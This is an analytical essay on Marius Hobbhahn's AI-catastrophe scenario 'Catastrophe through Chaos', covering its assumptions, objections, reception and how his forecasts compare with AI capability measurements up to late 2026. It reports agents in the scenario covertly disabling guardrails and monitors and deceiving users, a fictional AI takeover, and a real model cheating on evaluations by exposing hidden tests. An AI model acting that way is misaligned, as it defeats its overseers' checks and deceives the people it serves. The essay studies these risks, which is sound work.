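# Marius Hobbhahn's "Catastrophe through Chaos": the scenario, the objections and the record to December 2026

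## What the post says and what it assumes

*Catastrophe through Chaos* is a post about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that the researcher Marius Hobbhahn published on LessWrong, an online forum, on 31 January 2025. Hobbhahn describes what he considers the most likely way for AI to cause a catastrophe. In his scenario, AI progress speeds up, companies and governments make hurried decisions for fear of falling behind, and institutions fail to coordinate. War, misuse, seizures of power and loss of control over the AI become more likely at about the same time, and at least one of them ends in an irreversible disaster. Hobbhahn finds it hard to point to any single thing that goes wrong, which is why the title refers to chaos.

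Hobbhahn is co-founder and chief executive of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. According to his author page on the forum, he previously did a doctorate in machine learning in Tübingen and worked part-time at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Apollo was about twenty months old when the post appeared, having turned one on 29 May 2024 (*The First Year of Apollo Research*, Apollo Research, 2024). AI companies let it examine their models before release. According to the Foresight Institute's profile of Hobbhahn, Apollo's evaluations appear in the system cards (safety documents published with a model) for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, among others. *Apollo Research is becoming a PBC* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced that Apollo was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company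 that can take investors' money while keeping a stated public mission.

Apollo Research mainly studies scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *About Apollo* ranks scheming by the most advanced systems among the most dangerous risks of AI. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) compared it to an insider threat, in that the model appears to help while working against the people it serves. He also counts direct covert action, such as disabling oversight, as scheming, as he explained in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong. This broad definition matters for the post, in which agents routinely and quietly try to switch off their own guardrails.

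### Status and terms

Hobbhahn opens by saying that the post gives his personal views, which others at Apollo may not share. He says that many people have discussed similar ideas, and he claims neither novelty nor credit. The story is his median scenario for catastrophe, not his median scenario overall, and he thinks AI development could plausibly go very well. He uses "median" informally, since scenarios have no natural order, to mean roughly the kind of catastrophe he would expect if he knew one was coming. His default catastrophe scenario used to be close to Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", but with scheming appearing sooner.

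Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Transformative AI, or TAI, is AI capable enough to do most valuable mental work and to give its owner a major strategic advantage. Before Hobbhahn's post, Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes) had used the term for AI powerful enough to have world-changing consequences. Hobbhahn sometimes writes AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he seems to mean roughly the same stage as TAI. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, comes later and is far better than the best humans at essentially every task. Kokotajlo (2026) adds in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that such systems would also be faster and cheaper than people. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level to superhuman ability.

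The dates come from Hobbhahn's earlier post, *What's the short timeline plan?* (2 January 2025), where he called them his median timelines. They broadly follow the views of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who has since joined Apollo's board with a special duty to protect its mission.

### From faster progress to catastrophe

Hobbhahn gives the story in seven steps:

1. AI progress keeps getting faster.
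2. Many actors notice this and see that it could affect nearly everything.
3. The situation becomes tense, and people decide under time pressure and uncertainty.
4. A great many things could go wrong, from an AI out of control to conflict between states and concentrated power.
5. Every actor's behaviour is plausible, given its incentives and how little time and knowledge it has.
6. Institutions are badly equipped for such a situation, so society fails to coordinate.
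7. At least one part of the "powder keg" explodes, and the result is irreversible.

He compares the mood of this period to Cold War tension combined with the messy beginning of the First World War. He does not base any argument on the comparison, here or later in the post.

The steps do not explain why so many dangers should grow together. Hobbhahn attributes this partly to alignment, which he thinks has reached a "sweet spot" where developers can align TAI well enough for it to be a major strategic advantage but do not know how to align ASI reliably. This combination gives them a reason to race toward systems they may not be able to control. The alternatives, which he leaves implicit, would each remove part of the problem. If TAI ignored its instructions, it would be of little use to a company or an army, and there would be less to race for. If developers could align ASI reliably, loss of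 control would no longer be a danger, although war and seizures of power still would be.

Hobbhahn also expects the passage from TAI to ASI to take between six months and three years. He rules out a jump within a day because the later systems still need more computing power and better training methods, even though automated researchers now run many of the experiments. Humans contribute ideas and hold formal responsibility. On this timeline, the choices of ministers and executives still matter a great deal, but they have to make them in a hurry. An overnight jump would leave them no decisions to make, while several decades would give them time to pass laws, negotiate treaties and learn from accidents.

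The dangers then go from potential problems to very serious possibilities at about the same time. Hobbhahn says this might happen, for example, when people using the best AI systems become ten times as productive as people without them in almost all jobs. A drug company, a ministry of defence and a terrorist group would all want an advantage of that size, so it makes sense that he does not expect the dangers to arrive one by one.

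### The supporting assumptions

Much of the post lists background conditions, most of which the story needs. On safeguards, Hobbhahn supposes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, turn out easier to steer than people had anticipated. Developers train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training pushes it towards the better-rated ones, or with a variant in which another AI does the rating. This produces behaviour close enough to what developers want, without any advance in understanding how to make a model robustly aligned. Models still invent facts now and then, and they still pick up goals slightly different from the intended ones. Developers therefore monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning, and may have the model redo a suspicious step. Some failures get through, but the guardrails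 are always good enough that releasing the next, stronger system looks reasonable to its developer, which is a lower standard than being good enough for ASI.

In the scenario, rewarding models for results that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming, keeps working well. Developers then find ways to extend the gains to work that is harder to check, until agents can do useful intellectual work for several days without human help. Hobbhahn sees no further major hurdle to ASI from there. Models attempt tasks much as a human trainee would and improve through feedback from both people and other AIs.

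In the post's scenario, AI accidents regularly cause economic damage or kill people. Developers answer that every technology has accidents, self-driving cars included, and that the benefits outweigh the costs. Hobbhahn concedes that they are right "in a very strict sense", because the early systems do more good than harm, but the critics are worried about the later ones. Agents also routinely deceive users and covertly try to disable guardrails that get in the way of a task. The developers' standard reply is a joke, "Yeah, they sometimes do that. But they are also really good at coding." The scheming agents either make no attempt to seize extreme power or get caught when they do.

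One reader objected that all this rests on an unstated assumption that there will be no warning shot, meaning a serious but survivable accident that persuades people to act before a worse one. Hobbhahn replied that he had made the assumption explicit. He wrote that even severe loss of life, which would look like a warning shot today, "will look small in comparison to the benefits at the time". This claim is about how voters and officials will weigh deaths against gains, so testing AI models cannot settle it.

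No company has a decisive lead before ASI. At least three developers are within six months of each other when TAI arrives. Researchers move between them and details of new training methods leak, so competitors copy an improvement within a few months. The companies' leaders know that they are in a race and that the first to reach ASI gains an enormous advantage. They also have to keep investors happy to pay for the extra computing power the next model needs. Hobbhahn applies a term from AI theory to the companies, instrumental convergence, which is the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as money and power. He concludes that a voluntary pause or merger is extremely unlikely. People in the field call this situation race dynamics, in which each actor speeds up, or cuts back on caution, because it expects its rivals to do so. No company has a clear plan for the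 step to ASI. They lack theoretical guarantees for their safeguards, and even convincing measurements of how those safeguards hold up as models grow. Hobbhahn also considers their physical security, computer security and internal culture inadequate.

In the scenario, regulation is weak. The United States has passed no major law on the safety of the most advanced models, and lawmakers have weakened any requirements in the European Union. Hobbhahn expects the rules to be better than they were in early 2025, but they rely heavily on developers' goodwill, which the race has reduced. Most politicians treat AI as just another technology and are proud of their national champions. Debates about it turn into older arguments about innovation, Europe and America, or China. Governments have given their AI safety institutes, which test models and advise officials, little money and no strong mandate. There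 is also no "last resort war plan" that a president could use to overcome the failures of coordination.

In the scenario, the armed forces and intelligence agencies are half involved. They have long-standing contacts with the companies, help them with security and have run internal exercises on a fast takeoff, but they have not taken the companies over. They depend on company experts to tell them what a new model can do, and neither side is sure who is responsible for what. The armed forces and agencies understand that an uncontrolled ASI would be a very big problem, but they worry more that somebody else will build one first.

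The main international conflict is between the United States and China, which Hobbhahn considers the only two countries with both the researchers to build the best models and the state capacity to steer their development. Most Western governments support American measures such as keeping the most powerful chips from China. Britain has prepared early, and the Netherlands has some leverage through ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. American and Chinese academics who worry about losing control of AI continue to exchange ideas but play little part in the struggle for power.

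In the scenario, the public knows that AI is about to change the world but can do little about it. The typical citizen dislikes the technology, mostly because of jobs. Public opinion shifts a lot, but AI is changing so many things at once that the discontent never becomes a movement with a target. Influence stays with employees of the AI companies and some people in government and the military.

Several of these assumptions reverse hopes from the January post on timelines. In that post, Hobbhahn said humanity must at a minimum keep the models secure against theft and escape, and ensure that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly is not scheming successfully. He also listed hopes beyond this minimum, including trustworthy leaders at the companies, no war on the way to AGI and good enough international governance. Four weeks later he described a world in which security is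 lacking and most of those hopes are in doubt.

### Five ways for it to end

Hobbhahn lists five ways the catastrophe could happen. A country might gain a strategic advantage in AI, or seem about to, and the resulting tension could escalate into war. A state or a powerful malicious organisation might use AI to cause large-scale harm, for instance by developing a new pandemic pathogen. A company whose systems outperform people at every task might become too rich and powerful for any government to control, and then seize power. A country that controls ASI might seize power over all other countries. Or an AI that no person, company or government controls might be misaligned enough to take over.

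Hobbhahn heads an organisation that studies scheming, but AI goes rogue in only one of the post's five routes to catastrophe. In the other four, the AI can do more or less what its operators want, and the disaster comes from the operators or from the people who fear them. Hobbhahn gives no probability of a catastrophe and does not rank the five routes. He says it is really hard to predict which part of the powder keg will go off first.

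Everyone has reasons to go faster, and this connects the routes. Hobbhahn describes it in general terms, so an invented case may help. An American developer finds that its newest agent has covertly disabled a monitor, and its engineers ask for four months to find the cause. Two rivals are three months behind. The chief executive, who must raise money for the next model, orders a quick patch and releases the system. Officials in Washington are uneasy, but they will not hold back the leading American company while a Chinese one is catching up. The Pentagon asks for early access for the same reason. Planners in Beijing see this and tell their own developers to shorten testing. Each of these people could defend their decision, but together they have given the military a model with an unexplained fault and made the next Chinese model less safe.

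Hobbhahn expects each of them to blame somebody else afterwards, with excuses such as "my hands were bound because the other country was racing". He thinks these would be partly honest, since people read their own incentives correctly, and partly motivated reasoning under pressure. A misaligned AI would also have an incentive to stress the danger of coming second.

### Triage mode

Hobbhahn calls his scenario unsatisfying. He would much prefer that one component mattered more than the rest, because then he could reason backwards from it and choose a few important problems to work on. Because every problem in the scenario intensifies at once, he finds it very unclear what to work on. When people ask him exactly how AI goes wrong, he has no better answer than that many small things combine badly.

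Hobbhahn argues that more people in AI safety should switch to what he calls triage mode. He reasons that if the timelines are right and chaos is the default bad outcome, there is no time left to reach a world of very low risk, and people can only reduce the risk along the way. People in triage mode would drop any project without a clear route to impact within a year, because it probably will not get through both the basic research and its application in the real world. He does not want everyone to switch, but he writes that the number who do should grow as more evidence of short timelines comes in.

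## The reasoning, its relatives and the objections to it

### What changed since Christiano's story

Hobbhahn's default scenario used to be Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which has two parts. In the first, machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure, and society drifts away from what people actually want. In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence. Systems that try to gain power and multiply tend to succeed, so they spread unless developers weed them out. Eventually they come into conflict with humans, for example by ignoring a general's order.

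Christiano deliberately left out war, a fast takeoff and people being "asleep at the wheel", which he called exacerbating factors in the discussion under his post. He wanted a story close to business as usual, so that readers who doubted one of these factors would not dismiss the whole risk. Hobbhahn includes these factors, and they take up most of his post. Misaligned AI, Christiano's whole subject, is one of Hobbhahn's five routes to disaster.

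Both stories depend on partial success with alignment, which hides the problem in Christiano's version and makes the AI worth fighting over in Hobbhahn's. Christiano expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would most likely still have prevented the obvious disasters, such as AI systems killing people, for quite a long time.

Two objections to Christiano also apply to Hobbhahn. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, doubted that any single story could capture most of the probability, because AI could go wrong in so many ways. One of Wei Dai's examples was a country that lets a single AI run its whole economy to gain an edge over its rivals, until the AI turns on everyone. Hobbhahn's story is broad enough to include that case and many others, but it predicts less as a result.

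Carl Shulman's objection poses a bigger problem for Hobbhahn. Shulman thought intermediate outcomes were unstable. People with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI, and people who had lost the power to correct course would go on to lose nearly everything. If he is right, the "sweet spot" in which developers can align TAI but not ASI may not last long enough to matter. A reader of *Catastrophe through Chaos* similarly expected alignment to be fairly easy, with AI doing much of the alignment work, but still considered chaos the most likely form of catastrophe. Hobbhahn's argument depends on developers spending most of their automated labour on making AI more capable and too little on making it safe. The race gives them a reason to do so, but he does not show that they would.

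### Slow damage, interacting crises and the "hot mess"

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which a very advanced AI causes a sudden, overwhelming catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up and weaken society until some shock brings it down. Hobbhahn's scenario has features of both. Pressure accumulates across many parts of society, but over a few years at most, and the catastrophe may come suddenly. In Adam Bales's polycrisis model, several harms make one another worse and together do more damage than they would separately. Hobbhahn's dangers share a cause and grow at the same time, but his scenario does not require them to interact, because one alone is enough to cause a catastrophe.

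A long story in the comments under Hobbhahn's post is closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative type. In it, AI only doubles the speed of AI research, and superintelligence is still a decade away in 2030. Cheap robots cause mass unemployment. The government tries a universal basic income, which people resent, and then a ban on automation, which they evade by sending work to AI systems abroad. Angry voters elect candidates who simply repeat what an AI tells them, and the AI eventually takes control of a robot army. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but it suggests that a chaotic loss of control can happen without the quick transition from TAI to ASI that Hobbhahn assumes.

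The closest relative of Hobbhahn's argument is Boaz Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published in July 2026. Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, sorts bad outcomes into misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a shift towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess", meaning a disaster with many contributing factors and no single cause. He guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, it will be through a hot mess, which he compares to the First World War, since no party intended that war to become a four-year global conflict.

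Barak sketches one such disaster. People blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the building of data centres. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that does real but limited damage. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, so only the companies' own researchers and the national security agencies use the best systems. China stops releasing open models and starts a secret programme of its own. At some point one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

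In Hobbhahn's version governments do too little, while in Barak's the American government acts decisively and makes things worse. The difference matters to anyone who reads *Catastrophe through Chaos* as a case for stronger state control, because Barak warns that measures against one danger can worsen another. For instance, restricting the best models to trusted users may stop a terrorist, but it also concentrates power.

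Hobbhahn and Barak also disagree less about scheming than they seem to. Barak thinks that today's models show "bounded misalignment". A model may cheat at its task or pursue it too eagerly, but it rarely pretends to do the task while working towards an unrelated goal. Developers can therefore use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will collude. The agents in Hobbhahn's scenario mostly switch off guardrails for the sake of a task, which would still count as bounded misalignment. Barak does not rule out that more capable models will secretly pursue unrelated goals.

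Barak calls himself an optimist and thinks things will more likely than not go well. This is consistent with his guess about the hot mess, which only concerns the cases that go badly, as does Hobbhahn's post. Barak does not mention Hobbhahn, and nothing indicates that either took the idea from the other. Their agreement is still weak evidence, because they work in the same field, follow the same debates and chose the same war as a comparison. Hobbhahn also compares the scenario to the Cold War, but in that case four decades of tension between nuclear powers ended without a nuclear war.

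### Testing the logic

Hobbhahn's argument includes several routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough, and this raises the total risk. But his scenario also assumes many things at once, and each extra assumption makes that exact scenario less likely.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of both effects. Suppose the tense period arrives and each of the five routes then has an independent 6% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27%. Now suppose the story rests on ten background assumptions, each independently 80% likely. The chance that all ten hold is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The chance that everything happens as described, catastrophe included, is then 27% of 11%, or roughly 3%.

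That 3% is a poor estimate of the danger. Some of the assumptions are linked, since a fierce race makes weak regulation more likely, and many catastrophes would not need all ten. The powder keg would be just as dangerous, for example, if Britain had prepared badly or American and Chinese academics had stopped talking. Hobbhahn also claims only that his scenario is the most likely of the bad ones, which can be true even if a scenario this detailed is improbable.

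The independence of the routes is harder to defend, because Hobbhahn says that they all intensify together. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of a severe crisis, in which each route has a 30% chance of catastrophe, and that otherwise the risk is zero. Each route still carries a 6% risk overall, but the totals change:

| Hypothetical case | Five routes open | One route closed |
|---|---|---|
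| Independent routes | 27% | 22% |
| Routes that share a cause | 17% | 15% |

If the risk on each route is held fixed, a shared cause lowers the total risk, because the catastrophes tend to occur together. Hobbhahn's shared cause is alarming because he thinks it raises the risk on every route at once. In the example with a shared cause, closing one route entirely removes less than two percentage points of risk, while halving the chance of a severe crisis cuts the total from 17% to 8%. Hobbhahn finds it unclear what to work on, but this example favours work on whatever the problems have in common, such as the race.

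It is harder to say what would count against the scenario. If no catastrophe comes, that won't prove Hobbhahn wrong, because the post describes only what a catastrophe would probably look like. A catastrophe could come by any of the five routes, with almost any trigger, and still fit the scenario. The claim that every actor behaves plausibly is especially hard to test, because historians can nearly always find an incentive that explains a bad decision afterwards.

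The case for the scenario would still weaken if one company pulled a year or more ahead of all the others, if rivals agreed on a pause and let each other verify it, if developers showed that their safeguards hold up predictably as models grow, or if the dangers arrived one at a time, with years between them to respond. A catastrophe with one clear cause in an otherwise calm world, such as an AI escaping from a company under no competitive pressure, would be the strongest evidence against the scenario, but it would come too late to act on. Rising tension would fit the scenario, but it would also fit most other accounts of dangerous AI.

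### How readers received it

By October 2026 the post had 209 points and 17 comments on LessWrong, according to Hobbhahn's author page. None of the 19 later posts listed there has scored higher. Christiano's post has 437 points. LessWrong's members review each year's posts about a year later, so the review of 2025 comes at the end of 2026. A forecast displayed with Hobbhahn's post gave it a 14% chance of reaching the top fifty. At least four later posts link to it. Two are by Hobbhahn, one argues that AGI is not inevitable, and one is a guide to how ordinary people can contribute to AI safety.

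Most of the comments on *Catastrophe through Chaos* are friendly. One reader restated its mechanism more sharply than the post does, arguing that if developers release every AI system that does more good than harm in the near term, they will not slow down until it is too late. The reader considers this release rule reasonable from many perspectives. But it assesses each release separately, so it doesn't account for where the series is heading.

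Another reader questioned whether coordination had to fail, and thought there might be clever ways to change the actors' local incentives. These would be extremely valuable, the reader argued, because those incentives contribute to so many of the dangers. The shared-cause example above supports that reasoning. The reader imagined a particular actor steering important conversations, step by step, until rivals accept some minimal agreements, and did not expect a neat mechanism. The same comment admits that past geopolitical situations make this look unlikely. It does not look impossible, since Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But it took a near-disaster to produce those agreements, and a year may be too long in a takeoff as fast as the one Hobbhahn expects.

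Hobbhahn can more easily accommodate the doubt about government plans. He says that officials have no detailed plans for very powerful AI. A commenter found this unlikely because governments have protocols for nuclear and biological emergencies, but added that such protocols might be neither sufficient nor even sane. If the commenter is right, Hobbhahn would have to drop the claim that there is no plan, but his scenario works just as well if the president has a plan that fails.

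The most practical comment, apparently by the researcher Jan Kulveit (a reply calls the commenter Jan), proposed an emergency response team. The team, ALERT (Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team), had nearly come into being three years earlier, but a promised grant from the FTX cryptocurrency fortune never arrived. Other funders declined to give between $200,000 and $500,000, partly because they saw little use in preparing for periods of high volatility, while they put tens of millions into AI evaluations, Apollo's own field. The commenter thought about $1 million would still be enough to build something similar.

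The original proposal, *case for emergency response teams*, makes the team a reserve because the best people are too busy to sit waiting for a disaster. They would stay in their jobs, train in something like an annual war game and be on call, with the legal backing and division of roles in place beforehand. This suits Hobbhahn's scenario well, because a reserve can be set up without knowing where the disaster will start.

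Such a team has proved difficult to sustain. *ALERT*, a funding proposal on the site Manifund, reports that several people took up the idea in turn and each gave up. It concludes that the project lacks execution, not theory, and that organisers need to find out which reservists could leave their day jobs in an emergency. Sentinel, a project that watches for global catastrophes, began as a cheaper, more casual version of ALERT and at first used its name. *Sentinel*, a later funding pitch, describes the project's reserve team in the past tense but still calls the idea a great one. It asks for $130,000 to develop an alert system and run it for a year. A commenter under Hobbhahn's post, asked whether Sentinel had made ALERT unnecessary, praised Sentinel's forecasting but expected its emergency response to do more harm than good, and recommended that funders back a new ALERT to handle emergency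 response.

### Is triage the right response?

Hobbhahn's one-year rule would end a lot of slow research. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, argued in April 2025 that short timelines do not make such research worthless. If AI systems soon do much of the work on alignment, they can take over research programmes that humans have left unfinished. Without such programmes, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. The argument depends on the AI being honest and competent enough to continue the work, and on developers giving it the time. Under those conditions, an incomplete theory could be useful within Hobbhahn's timeline, even though its author could not have finished it in a year.

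In January 2026, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor asked whether effort counts for more in worlds where powerful AI comes soon. Short timelines leave fewer people to work on the problem, so each person may matter more, but they also leave less time for the work to take effect. Someone who gives short timelines a 40% chance might do more good by preparing for longer ones, if a long project can achieve much more there. Hobbhahn partly allows for this by asking only some people to switch. He does not say how many, or how they should weigh a quick project with a small effect against a slow one with a large effect.

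### What Hobbhahn did next

Hobbhahn's work since the post has stayed close to scheming. Of the 19 later posts on his author page, nine have the word in the title, and none has a title about war, terrorism or seizures of power. In March 2025 he argued that work on scheming should start with detection and then move on to prevention. That post and *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, published on 26 April 2025, both link to *Catastrophe through Chaos*. A year later he called for $100 million grants to automate safety work. Automation is a natural choice for someone who thinks time is short. It also makes Nesov's point more relevant, because automated researchers need something to work on.

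Apollo published an update on its work on 13 May 2026 and, three weeks later, a study on training monitors to detect scheming. On 8 October it published work on measuring how inclined models are to scheme. Hobbhahn has also testified on the subject in the US Senate, an experience he described in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*.

This looks odd for someone who says that no single part of the problem clearly matters more than the rest. Part of the explanation may be that Hobbhahn already ran an organisation with the staff and model access this research needs. A tool that catches scheming agents can also meet his one-year test, which a treaty with China probably cannot.

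Barak makes a better argument in an essay that recommends technical safety work because it helps in most of the bad scenarios. Reliable systems cause fewer of the accidents that frighten the public and push governments into sudden decisions, and officials need trustworthy AI if they want to use it for oversight. Evidence of scheming might also persuade rivals that they share a danger, which would give them something to agree on. Hobbhahn also notes that a scheming AI might encourage the race.

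The same work could also add to the pressure, because better detection of scheming would make TAI more dependable and so more valuable to companies and armies. It would reduce the chance that an AI takes over by itself, but would not stop a government or a company from using an obedient AI to seize power.

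## The dated expectations against measured AI progress

Hobbhahn's year-by-year list runs from 2024 to 2030. He published it at the start of January 2025, so the 2024 entry described the recent past and the others were forecasts. The timelines were medians, so he considered faster and slower progress about equally likely. He thought an AI that could replace a top researcher at a leading company might even exist by the end of 2025, or in 2026.

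He gave three reasons for these dates in *What’s the short timeline plan?*. First, AI had improved faster than most people anticipated since GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and he saw no strong evidence that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains. Second, the AI companies expected roughly the same dates, as did several people who had left them and so had less reason to exaggerate. Third, he saw no major obstacle ahead. Developers already knew how to train a large model, give it tools and tune it heavily, and he expected this approach to produce a system that could automate top researchers. He had once seen about a 30% chance that models would fail to make good use of extra computing time while working on an answer, but OpenAI's o1 and o3 models largely removed that doubt. He addressed one counterargument, Tamay Besiroglu's, that hardware limits might slow down AI systems that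 improve themselves.

Most of the evidence on task length comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

| Year | Hobbhahn's expectation | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI does 30-minute machine learning tasks fairly reliably, and 2-to-4-hour tasks with strong elicitation | Horizon of about 1 hour at 50% success in March 2025; about 20 minutes at 80% in mid-2025 | Unclear, and not a forecast |
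| 2025 | AI reliably does 2-to-4-hour tasks and sometimes medium-quality research, such as a workshop paper | Nearly 5 hours at 50%, but only 25 minutes at 80% for GPT-5; an AI-written workshop paper passed review | Tasks met at 50%, missed at 80%; research met |
| 2026 | AI reliably does 8-hour tasks and sometimes high-quality new research, fit for a top conference | Up to 27 hours at 50%; conflicting estimates at 80%; solutions to open mathematical problems | Tasks exceeded at 50%, unclear at 80%; research met |
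| 2027 | An AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company without any loss | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development; people still set the priorities | Not yet due |
| 2028 | Companies have 10,000 to 1 million automated researchers; AI can do almost every knowledge job | Forecasts only | Not yet due |
| 2029 | Robotics is much better; AI can do over 95% of the economically valuable tasks of 2024 | No comparable measurement | Not yet due |
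| 2030 | Billions of superhuman AIs work in every part of society | No comparable measurement | Not yet due |

### Task lengths and reliability

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They pay professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and run each model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

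The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks by November 2026. That is about 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one roughly every 4.2 months. This estimate is rough because the task sets are not strictly comparable. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, while METR (2026) put it at 131 days, or 4.3 months, with the task set it used in January. All three rates are faster than the one implied by Hobbhahn's list, which goes from 30 minutes in 2024 to 8 hours in 2026, or one doubling every six months.

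His word "reliably" is harder to judge, because a model that fails half the time isn't reliable in any ordinary sense, and a stricter standard gives much shorter horizons. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The previous best at 80% was 20 minutes. By the end of the year Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours 50 minutes at 50%, a figure discussed in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In February 2026 METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%.

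METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% figure therefore does not mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. A user who knows which tasks the model always completes can rely on it for those.

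Different methods give different answers on whether models could do 8-hour tasks at 80% success by late 2026. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was about 14. If the ratio for the 27-hour result lies in that range, its 80% horizon is roughly two to five hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites an extrapolation from scores on a wider range of benchmarks that puts the frontier at 26.7 hours in September.

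Naam considers that extrapolation badly misleading. He compares it with data on the tasks that OpenAI and Google employees actually give to AI, and finds it 133 times OpenAI's figure at 80% success and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. By that standard, the models of 2026 would not even meet the 2024 line. Naam also discusses objections to his comparison, including that some of the tasks may be impossible. This would distort the 80% figure in particular, because no model can reach 80% at a task length where more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible. But real work does include badly specified tasks, and a replacement for a researcher would have to cope with them.

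METR's numbers have problems too. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models, and some fell by as much as 20%. Two months later it warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Models also cheat, and the horizon that METR (2026) measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. The model had smuggled code into its submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another task it had extracted the source code containing the expected answer. METR also times people who are new to each task and therefore slower than an expert who already knows the project, so an 8-hour horizon represents less work than an employee does in a working day.

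None of these corrections is nearly large enough to offset a 27-fold increase. Hobbhahn was right about the pace of progress, and if anything too cautious, but the models became reliable on long tasks much more slowly than his wording implies.

### Papers and mathematics

Hobbhahn set a lower bar for research, where AI only had to succeed "sometimes". In spring 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One passed peer review, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as agreed with the organisers. Hobbhahn's own example for 2025 was a workshop paper, and workshops are less selective than the conferences that host them.

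A main conference accepted an AI system's paper sooner than Hobbhahn expected. In May 2025 the start-up Intology announced that ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics, had accepted a paper by its Zochi system. Zochi produced the ideas, experiments and text, while people made the figures and tidied up the citations.

The best evidence for 2026 comes from mathematics, where AI systems solved open problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and proof-checking programs confirmed some of the solutions. The best of these results meet Hobbhahn's standard of occasional high-quality new research. They do not show that AI can run a machine learning research programme, because that requires deciding which experiments are worth the computing power, whereas a mathematician can give a model an open problem and check the proof.

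### How close AI is to replacing researchers

In September 2026 Anthropic published measures of how much of its own research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development. A company will hand over the easiest work first, and the remaining 74% probably includes most of what makes a top researcher valuable, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude could replace 26% of the researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, supports this reading. Claude already matched or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was much worse at choosing goals.

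The volume of AI work is even weaker evidence of replacement. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

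OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for a full automated researcher, slightly later than Hobbhahn's 2027. Its next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), makes the intern look less dependable. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models), as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

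The most important evidence on 2027, and the hardest to check, comes from METR, which got unusually deep access to Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

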